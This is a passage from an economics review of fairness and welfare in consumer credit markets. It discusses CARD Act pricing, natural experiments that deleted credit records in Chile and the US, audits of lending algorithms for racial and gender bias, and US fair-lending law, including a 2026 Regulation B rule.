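Pooling can hurt safe borrowers, but it also limits how much companies can mark up prices for people who won't leave. The net effect depends on how large those markups were. Suppose 100 safe and 100 risky customers each owe $1,000, lending to them costs 10% and 20% a year, and companies charge exactly those rates, with no markup. If companies then have to set one price and 30 of the safe customers leave, the break-even price is 15.9%. The risky customers save about $4,100 a year in total, all of it paid by the safe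 customers who stay. The 30 who left lose whatever the card was worth to them, so borrowers as a whole are worse off.

Now suppose lenders had been charging safe borrowers 14% and risky borrowers 30%, and the new rate for both is 18%. The risky borrowers save $12,000. The 70 safe borrowers who stay pay $2,800 more, and the 30 who leave lose at most $40 each. Borrowers as a group gain at least $8,000, nearly all at the lenders' expense.

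Nelson found that the card market looked more like the second case. He estimated borrowers' sensitivity to price from occasions when a company repriced its whole portfolio, and found that opening a new account was burdensome enough to keep many people with an expensive card. The markup for the median-risk subprime customer, whose credit score was below 660, was over 40%. He then fitted a model to the market before the Act, imposed the Act's pricing rules, and solved for the new equilibrium. This separated the effects of the rules from those of the recession happening at the same time.

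Average prices fell, especially for subprime borrowers, and consumer surplus rose at every credit score level. But prices rose above what over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers were willing to pay. The subprime borrowers who gained most were those whose scores had recently dropped, because they kept their earlier rates. People opening a new card with a low score, such as young borrowers and long-time subprime borrowers, fared worse.

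Consumer surplus rose by more than lenders' profits fell, whereas in the example above it rises by less because some of the gains from lending are lost when good customers leave. The difference comes partly from insurance, since a customer whose finances deteriorate keeps the old rate when money is tightest. This protection was most valuable to people with scores of 720 or more. Nelson also found that the gains would have been smaller or turned into losses if markups before the Act had been much lower.

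A rule against repricing, like the information bans in the previous section, resembles the broad form of unawareness. Its effects on racial groups or on men and women would depend on how many people in each group had recently seen their credit scores fall and how many were looking for a first card.

### How much welfare credit reporting recovers

The CARD Act left credit records intact and limited how companies could use them. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied the value of the records themselves. In their model, people differ in how much they want to borrow and how likely they are to default, and both can change over time. Lenders see only each person's record of past borrowing and default. Competition sets the price p(h) for each record h equal to the average cost of lending to the people with that record who choose to borrow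 at that price.

They estimated the model on TransUnion data, partly by using the US rule that most defaults are removed from a person's credit record after seven years. They then compared three systems: the current one, one with no credit records, and an ideal one in which lenders know everyone's risk. The current system recovers about two-thirds of the welfare that would be lost without records, compared with the ideal system. If welfare were 100 in the ideal system and 70 without records, it would be about 90 today.

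The remaining third consists largely of people who don't borrow. Over 30 million US adults use no formal consumer credit, and the model implies that most of them would be worth lending to. Someone who would pay 10% for a loan that costs the lender 5% may have the same blank credit record as much riskier people. If lenders charge 13% to people with blank records, that person won't borrow and their record will stay blank. Blattner and colleagues call this the "no history trap".

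Shortening credit histories, or deleting defaults sooner, would help some people out of this trap because lenders could no longer tell them apart from people with good records. Prices would also rise, driving some safer borrowers away. In preliminary estimates, Blattner and colleagues found large gains for people with no history or with old defaults, and only a modest loss for the market overall. They add up gains across the whole market, so credit records could do much more or much less for a particular group than the two-thirds figure suggests.

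The estimate also depends on how people respond to losing their records. In this model, prices affect whether people borrow, but not a given borrower's chance of default. Records affect behaviour mainly through decisions about when to borrow. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, weaker records also cause more defaults. If that effect is large, the two-thirds figure understates the value of records.

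### What the estimates imply for parity rules

The assumption about lenders' profit matters most when applying these results to a parity rule, because it determines whether borrowers or lenders pay for any loss-making loans. Fuster and colleagues' model, Blattner and Nelson's counterfactuals and the model of credit records all assume that lenders break even, while Nelson estimates large markups. In a market like the one Nelson describes, a rule that narrowed price differences could also reduce lenders' markups.

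Blattner and Nelson also leave interest rates out of their model, so their figures cover who gets a loan but not what it costs. They assume lenders know how noisy the scores are in each group. US law generally bars lenders from using group membership, so a lender might interpret a given score the same way for everyone, which would change both the starting gap and the gain from closing it.

The most direct evidence about parity rules in these papers comes from the exams that Blattner and Nelson used to estimate their model. Before an exam, a bank lends more because a regulator is pressing it to approve more people, which is roughly what a mild approval rule would do. Of the extra minority borrowers, 6.9% defaulted within two years, compared with 5.5% of minority borrowers on average. That is about 13 repayers for every defaulter, so by the measure used in the worked example, these loans would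 help the group unless a default hurt borrowers more than 13 times as much as repaying helped them.

For low-income borrowers, the default rate was 13.8%, or about six repayers per defaulter. The standard error was 7.9 points, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Both figures describe only the first few people a rule would bring in. Closing a 17-point approval gap would require approving many more applicants, who would be riskier.

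These were also refinancing loans, in which a borrower replaces an existing mortgage, often to get a lower rate. Someone who is refused keeps the old mortgage and might default on that instead, so the new loans cause only some of the defaults. A parity rule for first-time buyers would be riskier for borrowers, because someone refused a loan would have no mortgage to default on.

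## Natural experiments with deleted credit information

The models in the previous section estimate what would happen if lenders knew more or less about their customers. Governments sometimes reduce what lenders know by ordering credit bureaus to delete records. In 2007, over 90% of countries with credit bureaus had rules for erasing defaults after a set time. These deletions are the closest thing to a real test of the broad form of fairness through unawareness.

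Deleting credit records also affects people whose own files stay the same. Lenders can no longer tell past defaulters from similar people who always paid, so they pool the two groups and reprice loans for both. A study that follows only the people whose records were deleted will find that they borrow more, but it will miss the people who are worse off as a result. The studies below try to measure the effects on both groups.

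### Chile's 2012 law

In February 2012, the Chilean Congress passed Law 20,575, which made every credit bureau stop reporting defaults for people whose unpaid debts totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) at the end of 2011. The law covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults, including 84% of the bank borrowers in default. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) studied the law using monthly records for every bank borrower in Chile.

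According to press reports, Congress wanted to help people who had defaulted because of a 2010 earthquake, although the data show no rise in defaults after it. The deletion happened once, and bureaus kept recording new defaults. Banks could still see defaults at other banks, because the banking regulator shares those records with them. They lost access only to the deleted records of defaults elsewhere, such as on department-store cards and utility bills.

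In the six months after the deletion, new borrowing by people with defaults on file rose by 41,000 pesos per person relative to people without them, or 46% of what the defaulters had borrowed before. That figure can't show whether total credit grew, because it would be the same if each defaulter borrowed 41,000 pesos more and nobody else changed, or if each person without defaults borrowed 41,000 pesos less and the defaulters didn't change.

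Liberman and colleagues therefore estimated how the deletion changed each person's apparent risk. They trained a random forest on data from before the law to predict defaults on bank loans, once with the bureau records and once without them. Without the records, predicted default rose by at least 15% for 53% of borrowers, nearly all of whom had no defaults on file. It fell by at least 15% for 16% of borrowers and changed little for the rest, who served as the comparison group. Using difference-in-differences, the researchers compared the change in each of the other two groups' borrowing with the change in the comparison group's.

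| | Predicted default rose | Predicted default fell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2.13 million | 0.61 million |
| Average change in predicted default (in logarithms) | +0.22 | −0.29 |
| New borrowing per person before the law, over six months | 215,000 pesos | 141,000 pesos |
| Change in new borrowing | −6.4% | +11.8% |
| Total change over six months | −29 billion pesos | +10 billion pesos |

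The beneficiaries' borrowing grew by a larger percentage, but there were far fewer of them. Across the two groups, borrowing fell by about 19 billion pesos (nearly $40 million), or 3.5% of the total. The median interest rate on small consumer loans rose from 26% to about 31% when the deletion took effect and to almost 35% within a year, while rates on large loans didn't change.

These estimates assume that the three groups would have followed the same trend without the law, as they did in the year before it. They also assume that the deletion did not affect the comparison group's borrowing. Liberman and colleagues tested this with people whose unpaid debts were just above or just below the 2.5 million peso limit. Among those whose predicted default barely changed, borrowing was the same on both sides of the limit. But everyone near the limit had a large default on file, so the test provides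 little evidence about members of the comparison group with clean records. If lenders also lent less to them, the true fall in credit was larger than 3.5%.

People could have replaced bank loans with credit from department stores, which had more cardholders than the banks had borrowers. Total lending on store cards did not change abruptly when the credit information was deleted. These cards charged about 45% interest, so few people would have switched to them from a bank.

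The people who lost most from the deletion were similar to those who gained most. About a quarter of each group came from well-off backgrounds, compared with more than 60% of people whose predicted default rose only slightly. Lenders find it hard to judge poorer people with short borrowing histories without bureau records, so a clean file had helped these people most. In an earlier draft, Liberman and colleagues (2018) reported that borrowing fell by 4.2% among lower-income people.

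Deleting records doesn't always reduce lending. Madeira's *The impact of information laws on consumer credit access* compares three Chilean laws. The 2012 law reduced loan access, total credit and welfare, in line with the results above. A 2010 law that deleted missed payments by people receiving short-term unemployment support had the opposite effect. A 2011 law that stopped credit scores from counting borrowers' loan inquiries had little effect on welfare. A missed payment during unemployment may be a poor predictor of whether someone will repay once they have a job, in which case lenders lose little by not seeing it.

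### From lost borrowing to lost welfare

The deletion could have raised total surplus even though borrowing fell, if the people who borrowed more valued their loans much more than those who borrowed less. To find out whether it did, Liberman and colleagues model a "low-cost" market of borrowers whose predicted default rose and a "high-cost" market of borrowers whose predicted default fell.

Competition sets the price in each market equal to the average cost of lending there. Under adverse selection, the extra borrowers attracted by a lower price cost less to lend to than the average borrower. An average-cost price therefore excludes some people whose loans would be worth making, so surplus is lost even before any deletion. Pooling raises the price in the low-cost market, which increases the loss there. It lowers the price in the high-cost market, which at first reduces the loss, but if the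 price falls too far, people take loans that cost lenders more than they are worth to the borrowers.

Liberman and colleagues use the natural experiment to estimate the slopes of the demand and average cost curves. Changes in borrowing show how demand responds to price, and changes in actual defaults show how average cost varies with the amount lent. They use the chance that a borrower falls further into default within six months as both the cost and the price of a loan.

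| | Low-cost market | High-cost market |
|---|---|---|
| Price before deletion | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Price after deletion | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Change in borrowing per person | −13,000 pesos | +28,000 pesos |
| Change in lost surplus | +106% | −73% |

Nearly four-fifths of the original loss was in the low-cost market, so the total loss rises by 66%. That increase is relative to the loss adverse selection was already causing, which may have been small compared with the total value of credit to borrowers. The estimate is also imprecise, because the estimated cost slopes are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Measuring defaults over a year instead of six months gives an increase of 42%.

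The result could also change if lenders charged more than their costs. High markups mean that borrowers value their loans more than the costs suggest, and if markups are highest for risky borrowers, a rule that lowers those borrowers' prices does more good. Liberman and colleagues had no data on individual interest rates, so they tried a range of markups. Deletion still caused a loss with markups of 25% in the low-cost market and up to 50% in the high-cost market, and it broke even at 50% and 100%, respectively. Nelson estimated a markup of over 40% for the median subprime credit card customer in the United States, so markups would have to be higher still to reverse the finding.

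### Bankruptcy flags in the United States

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act makes credit bureaus remove the flag for a past bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on the type of bankruptcy. About 800,000 people lose a flag each year. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) uses credit records from 2009 to 2018 to measure the effect on car loans, following 865,499 people who lost a flag for six months before and after removal.

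Credit scores rose by 17 points when the flag disappeared. The interest rate associated with the new score was 0.23 percentage points lower than the previous average of 9.02%, and people borrowed about $18 (about 6%) more per month.

To calculate how these changes affect welfare, Jansen and colleagues need only prices and quantities from before and after the flag is removed. They assume that lenders compete until they break even, so the price someone pays while the flag is visible equals the full cost of lending to them. That cost includes defaults, repossessions and paperwork, which therefore don't have to be measured separately.

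They express the price as φ, the monthly payment per dollar borrowed. For a loan over T months at a monthly interest rate r,

φ = r(1 + r)ᵀ / [(1 + r)ᵀ − 1].

On a five-year car loan, φ falls from 2.077% to 2.066% when the flag disappears, which saves about $2 a month on a $20,000 loan. If Q is the average amount each person borrows in a year, counting those who borrow nothing, the monthly gain to a previously bankrupt person is

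(φ_flag − φ_pool) · (Q_flag + Q_pool) / 2.

Here "flag" and "pool" mean before and after removal. Borrowers gain the full price difference on what they would have borrowed anyway, and on average half of it on the extra borrowing. With Q rising from $3,678 to about $3,892, each borrower gains 41 cents a month. Borrowers make 57.3 monthly payments on average before defaulting or finishing a five-year loan, so the total gain is $23.75 each, or $19.0 million across everyone who loses a flag in a year.

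Some of the extra loans cost more than they are worth to the borrower. The surplus wasted on them each month is

½ · (φ_flag − φ_pool) · (Q_pool − Q_flag),

which is 1.2 cents per person, or 67 cents over the life of the loan.

Lenders must still break even, so people who have never been bankrupt pay for the lower price. They outnumber people who have been bankrupt by about eight to one, so each loses only about $2.90 over five years. Their combined loss of $19.6 million exceeds the gain by $598,000, so the rule wastes about 3 cents for each dollar it transfers.

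Jansen and colleagues explain why the waste is so small. When the price change doubles, the transfer roughly doubles, but the waste quadruples, because both the number of misplaced loans and the loss on each one double. A small price change therefore transfers many dollars for each dollar it wastes.

The simple formulas assume perfect competition and no adverse selection. Markups don't change the answer if they are equal for both groups and stay the same after the bankruptcy flags are removed, and if both groups respond equally to price. Adverse selection would make the waste on loans to previously bankrupt borrowers smaller than estimated. The researchers found little sign of it, and removing the flags caused no significant rise in the share of loans that lenders wrote off.

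The cost to people who were never bankrupt is less certain than the gain to those who were, because Jansen and colleagues did not observe it but calculated it from the break-even condition. Their calculation spreads the cost over everyone who has never been bankrupt. But lenders can still see income, payment history and other information, so they may pool people who lose a flag only with others who look similar, as happened in Chile. If that pool contained one never-bankrupt borrower for each previously bankrupt one, each never-bankrupt borrower would lose about $25 instead of $2.90, and the waste would rise to nearly 6 cents per dollar.

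### Public records

In 2017, US credit bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies from consumer reports. The removed records were mainly tax liens and court judgments over unpaid debts. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates the effects on both people whose records were removed and people who never had one.

A year after losing a record, people were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their credit card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt, which suggests that many of them had wanted to borrow more than lenders allowed.

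Among people without a public record, credit moved between submarkets, which are groups of borrowers who look alike to lenders. People in submarkets where public records had been common lost credit, and people in submarkets where records had been rare gained it. Before the deletion, someone with a clean file stood out in a group where many people had court judgments. Total credit didn't change significantly.

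The overall effect was positive for people with low credit scores and for people in areas with a high share of African Americans. The area result is the closest any of these studies comes to reporting results by race. The positive effect contrasts with the finding for lower-income people in Chile, and with a general warning from Seth Zimmerman, one of the Chilean study's researchers, in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help."

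The US results measure amounts of credit, so they don't show how much better off anyone was. The extra card debt would help someone getting through a bad month but could hurt someone who later defaulted.

### Why one study finds a loss and another a cheap transfer

The Chilean and bankruptcy-flag studies differ less than their headline figures suggest, because they measure waste against different baselines. The 66% in Chile is the new waste as a percentage of the waste that was there before, while the 3 cents in the United States is the new waste per dollar transferred. Jansen and colleagues' formulas can be applied to the Chilean model's prices and quantities if the cost of lending to each group doesn't vary with the amount lent, which the Chilean data can't rule out.

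| | Chile's deletion (benchmark model) | US bankruptcy flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the beneficiaries' price | 49% | 0.5% |
| Rise in their borrowing | 25% | 6% |
| Gain to beneficiaries | about 2.6 billion pesos | $19.0 million |
| Loss to other borrowers | about 3.0 billion pesos | $19.6 million |
| Waste per unit gained | about 14% | about 3% |

On this measure, the Chilean deletion also transferred much more than it wasted, but it wasted more than four times as much per peso transferred, mostly because its beneficiaries increased their borrowing more. In both studies, the waste on beneficiaries' loans per dollar they gained is about half the percentage rise in their borrowing. If borrowing in Chile rose by only 11.8%, as the direct estimates show, the waste on these loans would be about 6% of the beneficiaries' gain instead of 11%.

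The type of information probably matters too. A US bankruptcy flag is at least seven years old when it disappears, and lenders can see what the person has done since. Many of the Chilean defaults were still unpaid when they were deleted, and a current default predicts the next one better than an old bankruptcy does. The Chilean study also allows for adverse selection, so pushing safe borrowers out of the market does extra damage in its model. It also measures the losses to other borrowers directly, and the 11.8% gain alone would not have shown the fall in total lending.

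### How a planner who favours poorer borrowers would read the results

Jansen and colleagues leave the weighting of the two groups to policymakers. They suggest that if a dollar is worth 10% more to a previously bankrupt person than to someone else, a policymaker might accept wasting up to 10 cents per dollar transferred, well above 3 cents. By the calculation in the table, a planner in Chile would need to value the beneficiaries' money about 14% more than the money of those who paid to justify the deletion.

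But a planner who wants to help poorer people needs to know what share of the gains and costs falls on them. Suppose the planner values a peso or a dollar 1.5 times as much when it goes to a poorer person, and poorer people receive three-quarters of the gains. The US rule would then be worth having if poorer people bore no more than about two-thirds of the cost, and the Chilean deletion if they bore no more than about 40%. Their share in Chile seems likely to have been higher than that, because the people who lost most were about as poor as those who gained most. Jansen and colleagues don't compare the incomes of the two groups, so we can't tell from their study whether the US rule meets its threshold.

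The public-records study does not report surplus figures to which a planner could apply welfare weights. A planner who valued access to credit for its own sake would welcome the gains for people with low scores, but one who worried about default would first want to know how many of them repaid.

### From deleted records to fairness rules

These laws removed credit information from lenders but did not impose demographic parity or equal opportunity. Demographic parity restricts whom a lender can approve, but the lender can still use its information to pick the safest applicants in each group. After a deletion, the lender is worse at identifying safe applicants in every group, and nothing stops the approval gap from widening.

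The deleted records also covered unpaid debts and bankruptcies, so the direct beneficiaries were past defaulters, whatever their race or sex. A group whose members default more often gets more of the direct benefit, but its members without defaults may also bear more of the harm.

The estimates cover short periods and particular groups of borrowers. The Chilean study follows borrowing for six months and includes only people who already had bank debt, not first-time borrowers. Within three years of the deletion, the number of people with defaults on file had nearly returned to its old level. The benefits of a single deletion can fade, as David Musto found for earlier US bankruptcy removals in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004). People who lost a flag got higher scores and more bank cards at first, but later had lower scores and more missed payments than their original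 scores had predicted.

A permanent rule could have effects that a single, unexpected deletion doesn't. The Chilean law covered defaults that had already happened, so nobody could default to benefit from it. If borrowers knew that lenders would never see their defaults, some would have less reason to repay, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' model. A permanent rule would also insure people against losing access to credit after a default, a benefit Liberman and colleagues don't count.

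Liberman and colleagues also simulated lenders losing information about a borrower's sex, a deletion much closer to the narrow form of unawareness. Predicted default changed by less than 15% for 87% of borrowers. Among the rest, women made up 98% of those whose predicted default rose but only 16% of those whose predicted default fell. This suggests that women default less often than men with similar records, so hiding their sex makes them look riskier, much as the gender-neutral scores did in the Florida courts. If borrowing responded to predicted default as it did after the 2012 law, it would fall by about 7% in the group whose predicted default rose and rise by about 7% in the group whose predicted default fell, with almost no change in the total.

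## Audits of real lenders and the limits set by fair-lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars US lenders from using sex, race and several other characteristics in credit decisions, which amounts to the narrow form of fairness through unawareness. Liberman and colleagues' Chilean simulation suggested that hiding sex makes women look riskier than they are. An audit of a US lender's records suggests that the same error affects actual loan prices.

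### Profits by group at an online lender

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software approves and prices these loans without human involvement. The researchers had every variable in the platform's risk model, which outside auditors rarely get. The platform is not allowed to ask applicants about race or gender, so it estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names.

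The audit uses a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. If competing lenders price risk accurately, loans to every group should earn the same return, so a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7%.

Comparing groups' default rates could mislead. If a lender approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default, a group with many applicants at 1% will default less often than a group with many at 9%, although the lender treats both alike. Comparing returns avoids this problem as long as each loan's interest rate reflects its risk.

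Coots and colleagues found that lower risk, which could produce lower returns without any mispricing, doesn't explain the gaps for Black and male borrowers. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and these borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so their loans should have earned slightly more than average. Differences in how carefully people shop around don't explain the gaps either, because the gaps remained when the researchers simulated every approved applicant accepting the loan they first asked for.

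The likely cause is miscalibration, meaning that predicted default rates don't match actual ones. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables. The substitute underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's prices fit this pattern, since at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

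Adding race and gender to the model corrected the errors, although it barely improved the overall ranking of borrowers by risk. Approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and rise by 1.5 points for women. Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points, or about $140 over a three-year loan of $10,000. Coots and colleagues present this model only as an illustration, because using it would be illegal.

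They conclude that the platform's pricing favoured men and Black borrowers, but a lower return for the lender doesn't always mean borrowers are better off. Suppose, as in the earlier sections, that funds cost nothing, lenders recover nothing after a default, and a loan at interest rate r is worth 2 − 4r to the borrower if repaid and −2 if not.

| Group | Interest rate | Share who repay | Lender's return | Average borrower's welfare |
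|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 25% | 85% | 6.25% | 0.55 |
| Cheaper loans | 17.6% | 85% | 0% | 0.80 |
| More defaults | 25% | 80% | 0% | 0.40 |

The last two groups have the same result in a test of returns, but the average borrower in one gains twice as much as in the other. The audit's result was closer to the third row, since Black borrowers defaulted more often at the same interest rate. Black borrowers who would still get loans under accurate pricing are better off without it, because they pay less. The 3% of applicants who would lose their loans might be better or worse off, depending on how often they default and how much default harms them.

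The test also covers only the prices of loans that the platform made, so a lender could refuse creditworthy Black applicants at random and still pass. Errors in guessing race from names probably make the racial gaps look smaller than they are.

### Six definitions applied to US mortgages

Mortgage lenders must report each applicant's race, so researchers can study approvals across almost the whole market. *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses 211.8 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and matches 39.3 million of the resulting loans to repayment records. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind.

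To partly make up for the lack of repayment data on refused applicants, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had applied more than once. The data don't identify individuals, so they used an algorithm to group nearly identical applications, and they estimate that over 92% of the groups are single people. An applicant approved by one lender and refused by another must be close to the borderline. The table gives the results for Black applicants relative to white applicants. Equalized odds has two rows because it has two conditions.

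| Definition | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Refusal rates | Lenders refuse Black applicants more often in every state |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among all borrowers | Black borrowers default more often, by 2 to 13 points depending on the year |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borderline borrowers | Black borrowers default more often, which implies a slightly lower standard for them |
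| Equalized odds, repayers | Approvals among people who repaid | Black repayers are 6 points less likely to have had every application approved |
| Equalized odds, defaulters | Approvals among people who defaulted | About equal, with lenders approving every application from around 15% of each group |
| Conditional parity | Refusal rates among similar applicants | A gap remains, but its size varies more than sixfold with the choice of controls |
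| Representativeness | Share of approved applicants against share of the lowest-risk applicants | Black applicants are slightly over-represented |

In the same market, a critic of lenders could correctly cite the gap in refusals among applicants who would repay, and a defender could correctly cite the higher default rate among borderline Black borrowers. In states where Black applicants do worst on refusals, they tend to do best on the marginal outcome test and representativeness.

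A lender that judged applicants only by their true default risk would pass the marginal outcome test, so the lenders here must be doing something else. They may misjudge risk. Elzayn and colleagues found that default models without race underestimate Black applicants' risk, and Coots and colleagues found the same for personal loans. Lenders may also consider other things that affect profit, such as loan terms.

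The results for repayers and defaulters cover only people who eventually got a mortgage. For them, a refusal meant more paperwork and perhaps a worse deal. People whom every lender refused may have lost much more. The study also leaves out interest rates, so it can't show whether the borrowers it counts as successes paid a fair price.

### Lower thresholds in poorer neighbourhoods

Another Federal Reserve study, *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), tested the effect of a constraint by using credit-bureau records to simulate a lender that sets a lower approval threshold in low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding region's. As in the worked example, the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

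With the same threshold for all areas, the lender approved 91% of people who would repay in richer areas but only 85% in poorer ones, because scores predict default less accurately there. Meursault and colleagues lowered the threshold in poorer areas until the two rates matched. They kept the threshold in richer areas unchanged, so nobody there lost a loan. In the worked example, by contrast, four people in B lost loans under the profit-maximising version of equal opportunity.

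In a test on later data, the share of people in poorer areas who got a loan and repaid it rose from 58.6% to 68.2% under these thresholds, while the share who got one and defaulted rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. That is about five new repayers for every new defaulter, so people in these areas gain on average unless a default hurts a borrower more than about five times as much as repaying helps.

The ratio of five new repayers per defaulter may be too optimistic. At that ratio, the extra loans would make money for this lender, but Meursault and colleagues report that closing the gap reduces its profit by about 0.6%, which implies fewer than four new repayers per defaulter. However, like Hardt and colleagues, they count a default on any account, which overstates the risk of a single new loan.

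Switching from a logit to a machine-learning model while equalizing the rates cut the gap from 7 points to zero and still raised the lender's profit slightly, because the better model more than covered the cost of equalizing. Meursault and colleagues count people who get a loan and default as worse off, but they do not fully measure welfare. They note that someone approved on much worse terms may not be better off.

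### What US law lets a lender do

US law recognises two kinds of lending discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages.

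The simplest way to meet most fairness criteria is to set a different threshold for each group, but the ban on disparate treatment generally makes this illegal when the groups are defined by race or sex, even if it helps a group that lenders have long excluded. Meursault and colleagues think that thresholds based on neighbourhood income might also be illegal, because where people live is correlated with race.

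The Act makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise be refused credit or offered worse terms. A lender must show that the program is needed and write a plan describing whom it will serve. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, has planned such programs for mostly Black areas that lenders once avoided.

*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the person suing shows that a lending practice disadvantages a protected group. The lender then shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need, usually by predicting repayment. Even so, the practice is illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well.

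Lenders often measure the disadvantage with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the other's. Employment regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The table shows this ratio for the worked example when the lender must use one threshold for both groups and default is valued at −2.

| Who gets a loan | Adverse impact ratio | Lender's profit | Welfare of A | Welfare of B |
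|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top band | 33% | 40 | 14 | 42 |
| Top and middle bands | 56% | 25 | 21.5 | 49.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | −65 | −3.5 | 44.5 |

Approving the middle band is best for both groups but still falls well short of 80%. It also costs the lender more than a third of its profit, so a court would be unlikely to accept it as an alternative that meets the lender's needs. The lender reaches 80% only by approving everyone, which leaves group A worse off than if nobody lent to it.

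### How lenders test their models

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders apply these rules. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. Reviewers first check each variable in a model. Some lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists and forbid the red ones. Lenders then test the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, for disparate impact.

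If the test finds a large gap, most lenders look for a less discriminatory model by removing one variable at a time and retraining. A few build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy because the original scored 0.50. Some interviewees thought this inconsistent, because lenders tolerate larger declines in performance as a model ages.

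Because they fear liability for disparate treatment, many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some also withhold the results of bias tests. An engineer might learn only that a model has to change, not what is wrong with it. One lender let its modellers use an automatic bias check but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs could reveal demographic information indirectly.

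The business side usually makes the final decision, and it can reject the fair-lending team's advice and accept the legal risk. Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated them more than lawsuits did. Without the legal risk, one lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review." The tests they described measure approvals, prices, model accuracy and the lender's losses, but none measures how much a default harms the borrower. The study didn't cover smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably.

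### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Pressure from regulators has since weakened. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, effective July 21, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The summary of the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes the amendments as clarifying what the Act requires. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency had never before taken the position that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

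The rule also narrows the exception for special purpose credit programs, prohibiting or restricting those that choose customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), by the consumer group NCLC, argues that this practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. The change sharply limits the one clear legal way for lenders to use group-specific thresholds.

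Disparate impact remains part of US law. Black and colleagues point out that the CFPB can't settle what the Act prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. But if lenders tested their models mainly because of examinations, many will probably test less, even if the courts disagree with the CFPB.

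The European Union's AI Act classes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and calls for bias checks, but it doesn't require equal approval or error rates. It also allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for those checks under strict conditions.

### Equal approval or equal accuracy

Caro and colleagues argue that US regulators and courts, which have concentrated on differences in approval rates and prices, should also consider differential validity. This means that a lender identifies good borrowers less accurately in one group than in another. They measure validity by the share of repayers in each group that the lender approves, so equal validity in this sense is the same as equal opportunity.

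Hardt and colleagues had already pointed out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while choosing carelessly in one group. Caro and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves half of one group with an accurate score and half of the other by flipping a coin. In the worked example, when the lender approves the safest 50 people in group A, 40.5 repay and the group's welfare is 21.5. If it picks 50 at random, the approval rate is the same, but only about 33 repay and welfare falls to −1.75.

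The two goals can conflict. A lender that drops a variable because it widens the approval gap might become worse at finding good borrowers in the group it wants to help. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Caro and colleagues announce a simulation of this trade-off but report no simulation results. They leave to future work how much of one goal to give up for the other.

They base their case on the purpose of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". They also suggest that accuracy may appeal to courts that distrust attempts to balance outcomes between groups. But equal validity, like equal opportunity, ignores borrowers who default, so it doesn't guarantee equal welfare.

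### What a welfare audit would need

To measure borrower welfare, an auditor would need to know how refused applicants would have fared with a loan. Elzayn and colleagues partly solve this problem by following people who applied twice, and Meursault and colleagues do so by looking at how people handled their other debts. A lender could find out more directly by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

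In the worked example, the lender could estimate the middle band's default rate to within 5 percentage points by making about 300 such loans there, at an expected loss of about $19,000. The same experiment in the bottom band would cost the lender six times as much and, with default valued at −2, would also hurt the average borrower who took part.

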